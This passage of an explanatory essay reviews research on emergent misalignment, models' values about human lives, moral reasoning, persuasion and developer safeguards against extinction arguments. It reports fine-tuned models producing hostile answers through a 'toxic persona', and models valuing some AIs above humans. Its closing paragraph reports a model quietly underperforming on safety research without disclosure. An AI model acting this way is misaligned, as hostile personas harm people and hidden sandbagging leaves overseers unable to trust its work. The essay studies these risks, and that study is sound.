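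In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice about the same subjects.

### Why does it happen?

The leading explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model had already learned from human writing. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million simpler patterns and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. One with an especially strong effect, which they called a "toxic persona", made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers when they strengthened it. Weakening it in a misaligned model made such answers rarer. Some models that wrote out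 their reasoning mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that an AI wrote from the same material did. The form of the training examples therefore matters as well as their subject.

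Other researchers point to what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, or to features of the training process. Domingues and colleagues say nobody can yet choose between these explanations because each rests on different models and data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

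To make results easier to compare, Domingues and colleagues put eight models through the same training on 13 sets of bad examples. They measured anti-human sentiment separately from seven other kinds of bad behaviour. If *r* is the rate of anti-human answers before training and *r′* the rate afterwards, their score is:

(*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A model that went from 10% to 55% would score 0.5, because that is half of the largest possible increase. The average score for anti-human sentiment was 0.25 for a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 0.46 for one with 14 billion, 0 for one with 27 billion and 0.35 for one with 70 billion. Size therefore had no clear effect. The two newest models were the most resistant, but the researchers suspect that the training method they used had less effect on the 27-billion-parameter model because of its unusual design.

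Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code, which caused the misalignment in the original study by Betley and colleagues, produced almost no misaligned answers to the same eight questions. This does not refute the original study, because Domingues and colleagues used a different model and a gentle training setting, in which each example changed the model about a tenth as much as in the experiments by Vetter and colleagues. But it shows that training on bad code does not turn every model against humanity.

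These experiments are poor evidence that models reason their way to pro-extinctionism. Many of the hostile answers do not favour extinction. For example, when Vetter and colleagues strengthened one pattern, a model produced the answer "One world, one people, all worshipping me", which would require people to survive.

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This suggests that the model had not been persuaded by an argument, since someone who had accepted Benatar's asymmetry would not abandon it after seeing 200 pieces of good code. A model playing a villain could still do serious harm if it controlled something important, but refuting an argument would not be the way to stop it.

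### Do models think life is worth living?

No published study appears to have taken models through the arguments for human extinction and recorded which steps they accept. Opper, an AI vendor, ran an informal poll that asked models whether humanity should be destroyed. GPT-5 voted no and called it an "extreme, irreversible harm", but an answer to such a direct question reveals little about how a model would respond to a careful argument. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, but this is a forecast and doesn't show whether the models favor that outcome.

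Researchers have tested some of the premises of anti-human arguments. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two psychological surveys to eight models from six companies. One question was whether human life, taking everything into account, is something to affirm and celebrate or something to endure and accept. All eight models chose to affirm it.

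The other survey asked how much the models agreed with statements such as "Most things and situations are harmless and totally safe." On average, the models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 adults did. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can think the world is dangerous and still be glad to live in it. But a pessimist needs to show that life is bad overall, and the models rejected that claim.

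The gloomier ratings may come from the later stage of training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been through pre-training with the finished model. The pre-trained version rated the world's goodness and safety about as people do, while the finished model rated both lower. A model trained to look for harm in every request might describe the world as more harmful. However, the comparison covered only one pair of models, and the human sample was self-selected and mostly American.

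The models' affirmation of life is not independent evidence about whether life is good, either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found that their moral concepts form during pre-training and that later training selectively changes them. If models learned from human writing that life is worth living, their affirmation adds little evidence beyond that writing. A pessimist who thinks the writers were biased could say that the models learned the same bias.

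### How do models weigh human lives?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and worked out a scale of values that fitted the answers. They described the value of *N* lives with the formula:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on whose lives are being counted. The researchers compared these curves to estimate how many lives from one group a model would exchange for a life from another. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. They also implied that GPT-4o's own well-being mattered more than a middle-class American's, and that the well-being of some other AIs mattered more than that of some humans.

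A preference for AIs over humans could support the case for replacement. But the formula makes these figures a bad guide to a model's views on human extinction. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from one million to ten million. Hardly anyone who thought about it would accept that, so the curve may describe a pattern in the answers rather than a considered view. The models are also old now. In the same study, more capable models had values that were more consistent and more similar to each other's, and most were more opposed to gaining power by force.

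*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Tse et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a sick human and a sick chimpanzee needed the same medicine. When the chimpanzee had the greater cognitive abilities, the models tended to save the chimpanzee. Human participants gave less weight to those abilities. If cognitive ability decides whose life matters more, a sufficiently advanced machine would matter more than any human. That view does not imply that humans should disappear, just as a doctor's decision to treat one patient first does not imply that the others should die.

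Models seem less likely to accept that a judgment about value justifies violence. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that models strongly endorsed helping everyone impartially but strongly rejected harming some people to help more, although utilitarians usually accept both ideas. If that holds for extinction, models should be more likely to accept Shiller's argument for voluntary replacement than the reasoning of Smart's ruler, who kills everyone to spare them pain.

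### Do models' moral reasons match their choices?

If a model's stated reasons have little to do with its choices, its answer to a moral question is weak evidence of what it would do. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether to steal a drug to save a life. They sorted the models' explanations into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the explanations belonged to the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults.

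Most models' explanations broadly matched their choices, but some models gave explanations that appealed to high principles and made the choices of a person concerned with rules or approval. This mismatch was smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning. Model size had only a small effect on the stage of the explanations, and asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

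Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them. The mismatches support this suspicion, but the high scores alone do not. A moral philosopher would also appeal to principles in every dilemma, and nobody would conclude that the philosopher was only imitating moral thought.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think sceptics have underestimated the models. An earlier team had asked philosophers to list the points a good analysis should cover for each of many dilemmas. Leading models scored about 70% against these lists when they discussed the dilemmas. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

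That is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh them, since a model with only 8 billion parameters covered 86%, a higher share than one of the three leading models. Weighing matters because reasoners who know the same considerations can still disagree about human extinction. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish identifying the considerations from organising them into a sound answer.

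Models may also weigh considerations differently before and after they answer. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of this research, describes a study of 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose which people a runaway trolley will kill. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to outcomes when they explained an answer afterwards. More capable models also relied more on outcomes when one group was larger than the other. This is some reason to test capable models on extinction arguments, which involve enormous numbers, though choosing whom to save from a trolley is very different from deciding that nobody should exist.

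### Can argument change a model's answers?

Discussion can change models' moral judgements, and so can irrelevant details. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated 1,000 everyday disputes for up to four rounds, and some models revised their verdicts more readily than others. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

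Lopez-Sola and colleagues let two copies of the same model talk freely for 60 messages and then repeated their surveys. Afterwards, the models rated the world as better and safer and were more inclined to think that morality is relative. Long conversations can therefore change a model's outlook, but these included no attempt to persuade the models that life is bad. A determined efilist might get a different result, and a model that had come to think all moral standards were relative might have less to say in reply.

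### How developers guard against persuasive arguments

How a model acts on a moral argument depends partly on the company that trained it. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test with 100 ethical dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while xAI's Grok did almost anything users asked.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Most of it explains the reasons for good behaviour instead of listing rules, but it keeps a few firm limits. One is that Claude must never help an attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity. Claude should keep to these limits even when it finds an argument for crossing them plausible, including an argument it thought of itself. The constitution allows Claude to reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics. But if its reasoning leads it to act against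 values that nearly everyone shares, such as opposition to murder, it should treat this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

If a user takes Claude through Metzinger's argument step by step and Claude cannot find the mistake, it may say so and even call the argument interesting. But it should still refuse to help anyone carry out the conclusion.

This policy is reasonable if convincing bad arguments are much more common than good ones. For example, a model might be given 10,000 arguments for crossing a firm limit, only one of them sound. If it has a 90% chance of accepting the sound argument and a 1% chance of accepting each unsound one, it will accept about 100 unsound arguments on average. An argument it accepts then has about a 0.9% chance of being sound. If the model accepted only one in 10,000 unsound arguments, that chance would be about 47%. A limit that no argument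 can override is therefore most useful while nobody can be sure how good the model's judgement is.

OpenAI reorganised its guide, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Its foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. A model that followed it would not act on its own theory of value to end humanity, since hardly anyone wants that. The boundaries still matter, because a user might be one of the few who do. OpenAI also wants its models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

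Critics can object that a limit firm enough to withstand every bad argument will also withstand a good one. In 1850, American law required citizens to help return people who had escaped from slavery. An AI with a firm limit against breaking that law would have kept helping slave-catchers, however well an abolitionist argued. If our own moral views contain equally serious errors, firm limits could preserve those errors.

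In Claude's constitution, Anthropic accepts that Claude may meet cases in which a limit feels wrong, or really is wrong. It argues that people cannot yet check whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust, and that in a few areas the stakes are so high that reliability is worth the occasional mistake. The limits only forbid actions, so Claude can always comply by refusing to take part. Claude can also argue that a limit is mistaken, and people can then change it.

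This reply is stronger when applied to human extinction than it would have been for slavery. A law that forced people to help slave-catchers did terrible harm every day it lasted. A mistaken ban on ending humanity could also prolong suffering, but extinction is irreversible.

Firm limits do not settle every choice that matters for human survival. The philosopher Lazar points out in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that an AI may face options that all carry some risk of extinction, or may have to weigh a tiny chance of catastrophe against likely everyday benefits. A rule against killing everyone does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the AI would also need good moral judgement.

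Developers also need to know when a model's moral views affect its work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done poorer work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. This suggests that developers cannot rely on a model to disclose its disagreement, though the finding did not concern human extinction.
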